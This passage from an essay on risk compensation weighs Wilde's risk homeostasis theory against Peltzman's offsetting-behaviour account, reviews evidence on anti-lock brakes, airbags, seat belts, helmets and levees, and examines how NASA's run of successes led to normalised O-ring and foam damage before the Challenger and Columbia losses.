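If each extra kilometre an hour is worth as much as the last, the driver doubles his speed. This multiplies the risk by four while the safer road halves it, so his risk ends up twice as high as before. With a logarithmic benefit, *s·b′(s)* is the same at every speed, so he speeds up just enough to cancel the safety gain. If the marginal benefit falls as 1/*s*², he keeps some of the gain. His accident probability falls to about 79% of the old level, instead of the 50% it would reach at his old speed, so driving faster cancels about 29 of the 50 percentage points.

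The 59% offset applies to a journey of fixed length. On a 60-kilometre trip, speeding up from 30 to 60 kilometres an hour saves an hour, but speeding up from 60 to 120 saves only half an hour. If the driver values every minute equally, the marginal benefit of speed falls as 1/*s*², where *s* is his speed. His risk per trip and the time each trip takes both drop by about 21%, so his risk per hour stays the same. The offset is therefore 59% when risk is measured per trip and 100% when it is measured per hour. A steady hourly rate would not prove that drivers aim at one, because this driver keeps his rate steady only by weighing the value of his time against the cost of a crash.

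The illustration also shows a weak point in Wilde's argument. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, he defines target risk as the level at which people think their travel brings them the most overall benefit, which puts him close to Peltzman. But better brakes change how much speed a driver can get for a given risk, so they will usually change the most beneficial level of risk too. Wilde's argument requires that level to stay the same, which can happen, as with the logarithmic benefit, but nothing in his four costs and benefits ensures it. Jackson distinguishes the two accounts by what drivers want. In the economic account, they want safety along with other goods, so they keep some of any safety gain. For full homeostasis, they must want the perceived risk to match the target as closely as possible.

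The economic account also has difficulties. Evans doubts that ordinary drivers are trying to save time at all. He describes people leaving work who wait for a slow lift and amble to their cars, and finds it implausible that they then start trading seconds against the risk of death. He also mentions a survey one August in Kuwait, where 30% of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around in air-conditioned cars to keep cool. These examples count against a model in which speed only saves time. Peltzman could reply that people also enjoy driving fast, but his model predicts less with each motive he adds.

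Drivers also seem to respond to some safety gains much more than others. In the illustration, the chosen speed depends only on *k* multiplied by *L*, so an airbag that halves the loss from a crash should make people speed up just as much as brakes that halve the chance of one. Evans, and O'Neill and Williams, think drivers react to better brakes and headlights but hardly at all to features that protect them only in a crash. If they are right, drivers aren't calculating their expected loss. Evans explains that death is too improbable and abstract to affect how people normally drive, and that a possible $20 fine does more to control speeds.

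Drivers who do weigh the risks may still misjudge them. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz add this to the economic account by assuming that people underestimate moderate risks but judge very low and very high ones fairly accurately, and so may take more risk than they intended. They prove that under certain conditions a regulator can make drivers better off by making their surroundings less safe, because the drivers then choose a level of risk that they judge more accurately. The proof doesn't establish how often real roads meet those conditions.

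### When people adjust

Injury-prevention workers need to know which safety measures people will offset, whichever theory is right. In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation. Vrolix sets out the four conditions he gave:

- People notice the change. Most drivers don't know whether their car doors contain protective beams, so they can't respond to them.
- It affects them, either physically or by changing how safe they feel. Better brakes make driving easier, while some motorcyclists find a helmet uncomfortable.
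- They have a motive to behave differently. A driver who is late for work has more use for extra speed than one who is out to enjoy the view.
- They are free to adjust. Police don't enforce most traffic laws rigorously, so drivers have plenty of freedom. A lorry with a speed limiter can't go faster when it gets better brakes, although its driver can still follow the car in front more closely.

Three of these conditions have counterparts in the economic illustration. Drivers have no reason to speed up if they don't know that *k* has halved or if they gain nothing from extra speed, and they can't speed up if they can't choose *s*. The formula leaves out the condition that people must be affected, so it gives the same result for a feature drivers feel every day as for one they never encounter.

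Vrolix also reports hypotheses by the Norwegian researcher Elvik, who expects people to adjust more to large improvements than to small ones, and more to measures that prevent accidents than to ones that make injuries less severe. He also expects more adjustment if people were already allowing for the hazard. For example, drivers who slow down because a road is narrow will probably speed up once it is wider.

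Individuals may also differ in how much they adjust. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli police records, found a link between safety systems and speeding tickets only among drivers who also had parking tickets, which suggests that people who tend to break rules adjust more.

Hedlund's conditions are rules of thumb. They interact, and he gives them no weights, so an engineer can't use them to predict whether drivers will offset 20% of a safety gain or 80%. But anyone can check them before introducing a safety measure, and they are consistent with some safety gains lasting.

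### Can anyone test the theory?

O'Neill and Williams think Wilde's loop is missing a part. A thermostat sends a signal to the furnace, but individual drivers get no signal to take slightly more risk when the national accident rate falls. They ask sarcastically whether motorists studied the accident statistics each year, and quote Wilde's suggestion that people learn from the mass media. In the 2002 debate, Wilde's opponents added that drivers can't learn the risk from experience either, and cited the popularity of lotteries as evidence that people understand probability poorly.

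Wilde's theory doesn't require every driver to know the national rate, since people can respond to how dangerous a road looks. This explains why they adjust in the right direction, but not why millions of separate adjustments, some too large and others too small, should add up to exactly the old rate.

A second problem is that nobody has a good way to measure target risk. Evans says the same of perceived risk. Researchers once tried to measure it by monitoring drivers' bodies, but they had apparently given up by the time he wrote in 1991. He warns that inferring perceived risk from accident rates instead would be circular, because it would only relate accident rates to themselves.

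In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde (1994) presents evidence from seven countries that the economy influences yearly changes in traffic deaths per head. He interprets this to mean that people accept more risk when driving brings them more economic benefit and pleasure. He may be right, but deaths per head could also rise in good years because people travel more. Without a separate measure of people's target level of risk, Wilde can explain any lasting fall in deaths by saying that the target fell.

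The theory also lets people compensate in ways a study doesn't measure. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, describe three ways people can restore their target risk. A motorcyclist in bad weather can ride more carefully, take the train or stay at home. A study that counts only motorcycle accidents may miss the last two. If people can also compensate by changing how much they smoke or drink, as the cigarette example implies, a fair test would have to count nearly every kind of accident and illness that depends on how people live.

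Evans complains that the theory became a "moving nebulous target" as its defenders reinterpreted it after each refutation and finally stopped claiming any observable consequences. An academic journal gave much of an issue to the debate, which he compares to devoting an issue to the flat earth. He concedes that drivers might be keeping something constant in their minds. For example, people who wear seat belts on modern motorways may feel about as safe as drivers felt on country roads in 1920. But this could be true even as the accident rate fell by 90%, so it doesn't support Wilde's claim about accidents.

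Some of these qualifications are reasonable, since feedback takes time and people do misjudge risks. But unless Wilde says in advance how long the delay should last and how large the misjudgement may be, he can always call a safety gain temporary, even one that has lasted ten years.

Driving simulators avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls the danger and can count every crash. Hoyes and colleagues had 70 people drive twice, once behind cars travelling at 20 to 30 miles an hour and once behind cars travelling at 30 to 40. The faster cars left less time to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. The researchers considered this drive riskier and expected more crashes on it if people didn't adjust. Instead, participants hit other cars significantly less often on it. They also started fewer overtakes with an oncoming car in view, and both differences appeared within ten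 minutes.

Hoyes and colleagues call these the clearest findings so far in support of the theory. However, participants also drove faster and followed the car in front more closely on the riskier drive, the opposite of compensation. The researchers attribute the close following to the difficulty of overtaking and admit that the higher speeds made things worse.

It is also uncertain whether that drive was riskier, since drivers have less reason to overtake a faster car. The researchers reply that people in their simulator still want to overtake at such speeds, and the total number of overtakes didn't differ significantly between the drives. But part of their evidence for the higher risk is the opinion of two people in a pilot study. And if the drive was riskier, participants ended up safer than before, whereas a thermostat should have brought them back to the same level of risk. The researchers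 explain that early adjustments can be too large or too small, but they acknowledge that any result would then have fit the theory.

Jackson's earlier experiment tested two more specific predictions. Wilde's theory predicts that a larger penalty for accidents will reduce them by lowering drivers' target level of risk, and that a lower speed limit won't, because drivers will take their risks in other ways. Jackson had 24 people drive four ten-minute sessions, with a high or low speed limit and a penalty of fifty cents or two dollars for each accident. Because the sessions were equally long, he was comparing accidents per hour, as the theory requires. The results were consistent with both predictions.

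The result for penalties fits Peltzman's theory equally well, since both theories predict that a driver who faces a larger loss will slow down. Only the result for the speed limit could favour Wilde's theory, and there he predicted no change. An experiment with 24 people driving for forty minutes each could easily miss a real difference.

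## How much of a safety gain do people take back?

In 1975 Peltzman claimed that American drivers had taken back the entire safety gain from features the government had required in new cars since the mid-1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He estimated how the road death rate had varied with income, speed, alcohol, the share of young drivers and other factors before the rules. He then used that relationship to project deaths without the rules, and compared the projection with actual deaths up to 1972.

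He found no improvement. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying this was the result he could put forward most confidently. According to Vrolix, he also found that pedestrians bore more of the burden of accidents and that accidents that damaged only property had increased. Both would make sense if better-protected drivers were taking more risks. Measured by total deaths, the offset share was about 100%.

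This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the projection. If deaths without the rules would have been 10% higher than Peltzman projected, rules that prevented one death in eleven would seem to have prevented none. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) includes both an attack on this kind of trend model and Peltzman's reply. Joksch built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily people could misuse the method.

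Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed that the standards saved lives. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* later examined data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and linked the federal standards to some 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas more reckless driving should have led to more of these collisions.

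Other economists kept Peltzman's general approach but found smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the period to 1981 and allowed for car weight, the number of trucks and the types of road used. They found some offset, but far too little to cancel the benefit to people in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman's estimate is therefore poor evidence for a full offset, since it fell to almost nothing with better data.

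### Anti-lock brakes

Researchers can test the effect of better brakes more convincingly, because they can give them to some drivers and not to others. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes the Munich taxi study, which tested Wilde's prediction that better brakes bring no lasting safety gain. The researchers assigned otherwise identical taxis at random, so cautious drivers couldn't choose the safer cars. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

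The two groups had nearly the same number of accidents, but Vrolix reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes braked extremely hard more often, drove faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also got into more situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

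To calculate an offset share, we need to know how much the brakes should have reduced crashes. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites an analysis of German crash data which predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10 to 15% if every car had the brakes. If the taxis should have had 10 to 15% fewer crashes and had no fewer, the offset share is 100%. But the prediction covers only severe crashes, while the taxi figure covers all crashes. The offset in harm would be smaller if Evans is right that the induced crashes were milder, but Vrolix describes a further year of data from the same company in which the two groups' accidents were equally severe.

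Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport, and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. At 80 kilometres an hour, that is about 13 metres closer. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 41 metres to stop from that speed, so anti-lock brakes would have to shorten the stop by nearly a third to make up for the smaller gap. The study was observational, though, so the brakes may not have caused the difference. Hurried drivers may simply have had newer cars.

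In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, Grant and Smiley let some of them experience the extra control that anti-lock brakes provide. These drivers then accelerated faster, pressed the brake pedal harder and drove faster round a curve than people who hadn't experienced it.

Crash records from ordinary drivers also suggest that anti-lock brakes did less good than engineers expected, but the reasons are less clear. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models that had no anti-lock brakes in the 1991 model year and had them as standard in 1992. In Texas, 20.0% of the 1991 cars' crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 15.7% of the 1992 cars' crashes. Some of that difference was unrelated to the brakes, since other 1992 cars also had relatively fewer wet-road crashes than 1991 ones.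 After correcting for this, Evans estimated that the brakes reduced the risk of a crash on wet roads by 18%, assuming they made no difference on dry ones.

For the five states combined, the reduction on wet roads was 10%. Relative to other kinds of crash, the cars also had a 22% lower risk of hitting a pedestrian but a 39% higher risk of rolling over. Because the method compares one kind of crash with another, it can't measure changes in the total number of crashes.

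Evans found that in two-vehicle collisions on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. These figures nearly cancel out, which could happen even if nobody drove less carefully, because a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for a car without anti-lock brakes to stop behind it. On dry roads, cars with the brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front. That suggests closer following or higher speeds, but the standard error is 15 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

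Deaths also shifted in a way we wouldn't expect from Peltzman's account. Farmer and colleagues found that cars with anti-lock brakes were in fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, but in about 24% more that killed their own occupants. The increase was largest for cars that rolled over or ran off the road. Drivers may have been going faster. Another possible explanation is that anti-lock brakes let drivers steer while braking hard, so somebody who swerves in a panic may leave the road instead of skidding straight ahead. In 2000, Hertz repeated an earlier study with additional cars, and the only statistically significant increase left was in rollovers.

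Insurance records suggest that anti-lock brakes have a small overall effect. Evans cites an American study that found no change in the frequency or severity of crashes among cars with the brakes. In Canada, owners of these cars made 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe. If severity means cost, the total cost was almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.001). But another study found that the brakes reduced the risk of a crash by 6 to 8%, so the safety gain may not be fully offset.

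### Airbags

In 2006, the transport economist Clifford Winston and his colleagues Maheshri and Mannering studied anti-lock brakes and airbags together in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*. They analysed data from 1992 to 1996 on more than 1,300 drivers in Washington State, according to HealthDay's *Car safety improvements may not be working* (2006). They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get the devices, so a simple comparison would make the devices look more effective than they were. In their own analysis, neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

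The sample is too small to support such a strong conclusion. Suppose half of the 1,300 drivers had a device that prevented 10% of crashes, and that one driver in twenty would otherwise have crashed each year. Over five years, the drivers without the device would have about 162 crashes and those with it about 146. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 16 crashes, so the researchers could easily have missed the whole benefit. They could say even less about deaths, because at the American death rate 1,300 drivers would have about one fatal accident in five years.

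Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so if drivers didn't react to them, collisions would stay the same, as Winston and colleagues found. The only result left to explain is that injuries didn't fall, and the expected fall was small. The University of Washington's *Newer less aggressive air bags protect adults and pose less risk* (2006) reports that early airbags reduced the risk of death in a crash by 10% for an average front-seat occupant.

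Insurance claims provide some evidence that drivers reacted to airbags. Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models that got a driver's airbag as standard. Relative to other cars, injury claims rose for 16 of the models and claims for collision damage rose for 18. Injuries caused by airbags might explain some of the extra injury claims, but not the increase in collisions. A larger analysis by Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims increased in two of four yearly comparisons.

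### Seat belts

Seat belts are harder to study than brakes because people decide every day whether to wear them. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most of the research can't detect an offset because it uses police reports, which include only people who crashed. Suppose a belt halves the risk of dying in a crash, but drivers who wear one crash 20% more often. A researcher who looks only at crashes will find that belts reduce deaths by 50%, but the true reduction for all drivers is 40%.

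They report that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60% according to crash tests and studies of police records, but by about 10% according to studies of whole states. They think the estimates differ because the crash-based studies don't account for changes in behaviour or for careful people being more likely to wear belts. Only the changes in behaviour offset the safety gain, since the greater use of belts by careful people just makes the crash-based estimates too high.

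State seat belt laws allow a fairer test because they took effect at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a law in the same year. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined this comparison with data on belt use. They reasoned that if belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists would die as belt use rose. They found no significant evidence of such an increase. Belts did reduce deaths, but by much less than the government had estimated.

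Anderson, Liang and Sabia's *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* reproduced the original finding that seatbelt laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 4 to 6%. It then added 22 years of data and used a newer statistical method. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, reports that this updated analysis found a reduction of 5 to 9% for primary laws, which allow police to stop a car just because somebody isn't wearing a belt.

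These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 40 to 60% from crash-based studies, because a law persuades only some people to buckle up. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and a law raises their use from 50% to 70%, we would expect about 12% fewer deaths, even if nobody drives differently. The gain would be smaller still if the people who obeyed were already careful drivers. Leonard Evans allows for this and puts the offset for belt laws between −20% and 10%.

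Other researchers have found a larger offset. Harvey and Durbin studied Britain's 1983 seat belt law and found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They were cautious about attributing the increases to the law. William Evans and John Graham examined all fifty American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws reduced deaths in cars by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7%, motorcyclist deaths by 3.4% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

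To turn these into a rough offset share, suppose that of every 100 people killed on the roads, 75 are in cars, 15 are pedestrians, eight are motorcyclists and two are cyclists. The law saves six people in cars, but nearly two more people die outside them, so the offset share is 31%. Even if the study is right, drivers took back less than a third of the gain. But the extra deaths were among people whom the belts didn't protect and who had no say in the added risk.

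Experiments on individual drivers have had mixed results. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts with and without a belt. Those who started without a belt went faster once they put one on. Janssen asked Dutch drivers who didn't normally wear belts to wear them on a 105-kilometre motorway route, and they also sped up. In a follow-up, new wearers were still driving faster and following other cars more closely. However, Leonard Evans cites a test-track study in which putting on or removing a belt had no consistent effect on speed, and field studies in which drivers required by law to wear belts behaved as researchers would expect non-wearers to behave.

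### Helmets

In *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews* (2002), Thompson asked researchers to examine all the evidence instead of choosing individual studies. Esmaeilikia and colleagues did this for bicycle helmets in 2019. Of the 23 studies they found, 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results, and two supported it, both from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, people wearing helmets rode more safely. That doesn't prove that helmets make people careful, because careful people may be more likely to wear them.

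A French trial avoided this problem by assigning helmets at random. Messiah and colleagues recorded the speeds of 587 cyclists and found that men rode 2.4 kilometres an hour faster with helmets than without, while women showed no difference. For a man who normally rides at 20 kilometres an hour, that adds about a quarter to the energy of a crash. The researchers still thought the extra speed was unlikely to cancel the helmet's protection. In a Norwegian experiment by Fyhri and colleagues, regular helmet users rode more slowly after taking their helmets off, but people who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed with or without it.

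Evidence from motorcycle helmet laws is mixed. One study of American helmet laws estimated that they reduced crashes by 18 to 32%. A helmet can't prevent a crash by itself, so if the estimate is right, either riders became more careful or people rode less. Leonard Evans describes a Nigerian state where motorcyclist deaths rose from 5 to 18 in the two years after a helmet law, while the number of registered motorcycles rose by only a third. He doubts the figures, partly because the authorities may have been getting better at recording casualties and partly because much larger studies found nothing similar.

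### More people in harm's way

People can also use up a safety gain without becoming less careful. Levees, the embankments that keep rivers from flooding the surrounding land, make it more attractive to build there. The new buildings add to what a flood could damage, and geographers call this growth the levee effect.

Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain that floods once every 20 years, so an average of 50 houses flood each year. The town builds a levee that keeps out all but a once-in-a-century flood, which reduces the average to 10. Developers then build another 2,000 houses behind the levee, and the average rises to 30. The new houses have offset half of the gain, although each house is still five times as safe as the original houses were before the levee. If the developers had built 4,000 houses, they would have offset all of it.

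The average also doesn't show how concentrated the losses are. The town used to lose up to 1,000 houses in a flood, and with 2,000 new ones it can lose 3,000 in a single night. Most residents will never have seen the river come over the levee, so they have little warning from experience.

As with any growth in use, only the houses that people wouldn't have built without the levee should be attributed to it. If the 2,000 families would otherwise have moved to another flood plain with no levee, they are better off behind this one.

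Driver training can increase exposure in a similar way. Peck reviewed Canadian studies of new drivers and concluded that any benefit of training was too small to offset the accidents from extra driving. A course could make each hour of driving safer and still lead to more crashes if it got more teenagers to drive.

### Is it because people can feel the brakes?

Drivers seem to take back more of the safety gain from better brakes than from seat belts, as Hedlund's conditions would suggest. This is probably because they notice when brakes are better and can use them to go faster. The Oslo study supports this explanation. Sagberg and colleagues concluded that drivers compensated more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags.

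Drivers with studded tyres took back only part of the safety gain. Rumar and colleagues secretly measured the speeds of Swedish drivers on a bend and found that cars with studded tyres went faster, but not by enough to use up all the extra grip. The cars with studded tyres were still less likely to skid than cars with ordinary tyres.

However, brakes could have a larger offset share than belts even if drivers reacted to both in exactly the same way. Anti-lock brakes and airbags should each prevent about 10% of the harm, while a belt prevents about 45% of deaths. Suppose 100 people would have died without any of these devices, and that each device leads drivers to take enough extra risk to multiply deaths by 1.1:

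| Device | Deaths if nobody drives differently | Deaths with riskier driving | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | 90 | 99 | 90% |
| Airbag | 90 | 99 | 90% |
| Seat belt | 55 | 60.5 | 12% |

A small change in behaviour can cancel a small safety gain but not a large one. This could explain why some researchers found a nearly full offset for airbags, which drivers can't feel working until they crash. For the same reason, a low offset share for seat belts doesn't prove that people ignore them. Changes in speed or following distance are better evidence of how people react, and that evidence is still stronger for anti-lock brakes than for belts. Taxi drivers in both Munich and Oslo drove more aggressively with anti-lock brakes, while experiments with belts have had conflicting results.

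Some highly visible improvements have nevertheless kept much of their benefit. Vrolix cites a review by Elvik, who found that lighting a previously unlit road reduced fatal accidents in the dark by an average of 64% and injury accidents by 28%. Drivers could use the light to go faster, and some probably do, since about a fifth of the individual estimates showed an increase in accidents. But the average reduction is large, so drivers can't have taken back the whole gain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without them, although cautious riders may have been more likely to buy the brakes.

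The results for small cars are harder to reconcile with the idea that people respond only to protection that helps them drive. Leonard Evans calculated that a driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed as one in a crash between two large cars. Yet crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths per registered car, even after he corrected for drivers' ages, so these crashes must have been about 70% rarer. If this was entirely because people drove large cars less carefully, they took back 175% of the protection that the extra size gave them. But drivers chose their own cars, and those who chose small ones may also drive less or be more cautious to begin with.

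## What do organisations do with a long run of success?

The managers of a space programme or a bridge-building firm usually can't sense their safety margin as directly as a driver can feel better brakes, so they judge it from their record. If nothing has gone wrong for years, they may decide that the work is safer than they thought, and that they can safely run fewer tests, tighten the schedule or try a bolder design.

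*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) examines how NASA responded to repeated success before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. After a run of successes, people can assume that a failure is as likely next time as it was the first time, or they can take each success as evidence that the risk is lower than they believed. Managers who take the second view have a reason to economise. They might drop a test that has never found a fault, and if the next launch also succeeds, they will conclude that the test was unnecessary.

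Starbuck and Milliken use the term "fine-tuning" for the way organisations reduce safety margins after repeated success. They argue that it happens because engineers and managers try to learn from experience while pursuing partly inconsistent goals. For example, an engineer who isn't sure how strong a part must be will make it stronger than necessary, and a manager who sees that the extra strength has never been used will want to save the money. Each round of fine-tuning makes success less likely, and the process continues until something serious fails.

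A record of success may not show that risk is rising. Suppose a company's process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, and after every ten successful runs the company trims a check, doubling the chance of failure each time. The company still has a 73% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. The next run would then have a 3.2% chance of failing, 32 times the original rate. A company that never trimmed a check would have a 95% chance of completing the same 50 runs without a failure, so a clean record would barely help an outsider tell the two companies apart.

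### What 24 safe flights can show

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last launch, according to Vice's *How mistakes were made*, and had brought every crew home. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much anyone could learn from that. Imagine somebody who starts with no opinion and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the true rate is higher than *p* is:

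*Probability that the rate exceeds p = (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹*

After 24 successful flights, this person should still allow a 5% chance that NASA would lose a shuttle on more than 11.3% of flights, or about one in nine. A standard method that doesn't use a starting opinion gives nearly the same upper limit, 11.7%. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after only four flights, when the Bayesian limit was 45%.

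In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management's estimates went as low as 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if management was right. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have become only slightly more confident in management's figure after the 24 successes, going from 50% to 56%. Reaching 95% would have taken about 294 safe flights in a row. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles.

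Even these calculations are generous, because they assume the next flight will be like the earlier ones. The forecast for Challenger's final launch was colder than for any previous launch, so the earlier launches, however many there were, could not show how such cold would affect the shuttle.

### From warning to baseline

The record also contained warnings. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters made of segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found damage when they recovered the boosters.

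The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarised her study of why NASA kept flying. The process she found has four steps:

1. Engineers find damage that the design didn't predict.
2. They review it and find reasons to believe that the joint can tolerate it.
3. Managers accept the risk formally, and the shuttle flies again.
4. Engineers now expect this much damage, so only worse damage will worry them.

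When worse damage appears, they repeat the same steps from the new baseline. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She considers the first acceptance the critical decision because it set a precedent for the rest. Each later decision looked minor and correct by itself, and the people involved didn't notice that the decisions all went in the same direction.

By mid-1985, the rings were eroding on every flight, and this reassured the engineers. They had introduced a procedure that positioned the rings properly but made erosion more likely, so they took the erosion as proof that they understood the joint. They also believed that the second ring in each pair would hold if the first failed.

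The engineers found the worst ring damage so far after a launch in January 1985, when the shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights at about −7°C. They suspected the cold, but many other things had damaged the rings before and they didn't expect such weather to return, so they didn't hurry to test the rings at low temperatures. A year later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger in the cold. After years of formal acceptances, the people who wanted to stop had to prove their case. NASA's rules required a quantitative argument, and the engineers had no test data to support one.

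The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry, was harsher on management. It concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that managers had followed every launch rule, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. She also found that the engineers who protested had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged rings. If managers had thought the launch unsafe, she points out, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was much warmer.

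The schedule pressure was nevertheless real. Vice quotes a NASA manager's reply to the engineers: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Vaughan argues that the pressure was so familiar that nobody had to mention the schedule. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) says that a memoir by Allan McDonald, who had directed Thiokol's booster project, differs somewhat from Vaughan's work in its understanding of the disaster. Her account of the years before the launch doesn't depend on what the managers were thinking that night.

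Feynman compared the earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 objected that people playing Russian roulette know they might die, whereas NASA's staff thought they were dealing with a minor problem. Feynman is right that the earlier flights were little evidence of safety, but the process is harder to stop when, as the board observed, nobody involved believes they are gambling.

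### Columbia

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew. Columbia returned from the first shuttle flight, in 1981, so damaged that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the next 22 years, including repeated foam losses from the left bipod ramp, a piece of foam shaped by hand near the point where the shuttle was attached to the tank.

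| Date | Damage | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of foam from the ramp | Declared an anomaly, then closed the case after repairing the tiles but not the cause |
| June 1992 | Foam from the ramp; the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| April 1993 | A large area of damaged tiles | Called it "in family", meaning within past experience |
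| October 2002 | Foam from the ramp dented the insulation on a booster | Didn't declare an anomaly, and let the deadline for an explanation slip past the next two flights |
| January 2003 | Foam from the ramp hit Columbia's left wing | Treated it as a maintenance matter during the flight |

NASA's rules required staff to resolve an anomaly, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. In October 2002, managers decided not to declare one, so the requirement did not apply. They were trying to meet a deadline for the International Space Station, the kind of pressure that Rasmussen's model describes. Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam had made a hole in its wing, and all seven astronauts died.

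At the review before the next flight in 2002, managers saw a slide stating that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the Bayesian formula, 112 successes still leave an upper limit on the chance of such damage of 2.6%, or one flight in 38. But most of those flights gave little evidence of what would happen when a large piece of foam came off. The same slide listed only three known flights on which the ramp had lost foam, and three harmless cases leave an upper limit of 53%.

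The review also included an estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that whoever calculated this had left out three known foam losses, treated the right ramp as equally likely to shed foam although nobody had seen it do so, and assumed no losses on flights without usable pictures. The Board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good pictures, a rate of about 10%.

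A count of safe landings also fails to show which were narrow escapes. In December 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The bare patch happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later told the investigators that the shuttle might have burned through without the plate. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera during that flight, but in 2003 managers declined to request pictures of Columbia's wing.

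NASA tightened its safety system after Challenger, but the improvement didn't last. University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research by Polidoro, who found that organisations concentrate on safety after a serious error and then return to other priorities as its effect fades. During the 1990s, NASA moved work to contractors and cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. In 1996, a safety panel concluded that these changes had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blames government budget cuts, so we can't attribute all the changes to overconfidence.

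The shuttle cases are better evidence of drift than most accident investigations, because NASA recorded its decisions before anybody knew how they would turn out. Its managers weren't simply reckless, since NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months, when staff found faulty wiring or cracks in a part that could obviously destroy a shuttle. They normalised damage when they couldn't see how it would lead to disaster. However, both histories ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone. Vaughan's theory explains how drift can happen, but not how often an accepted anomaly leads to an accident.

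### Stretching a proven design

After a run of success, engineers can also use up their safety margin by building something bigger. The AISC (2006), an American steel construction institute, recounts Galileo's stories of ships and obelisks that broke after their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller, successful ones. If a builder doubles every dimension of a stone beam, its weight grows eightfold and the stress from that weight doubles. A beam that uses 20% of its strength to support itself would use 40% after one doubling and 80% after two, and a third doubling would break it.

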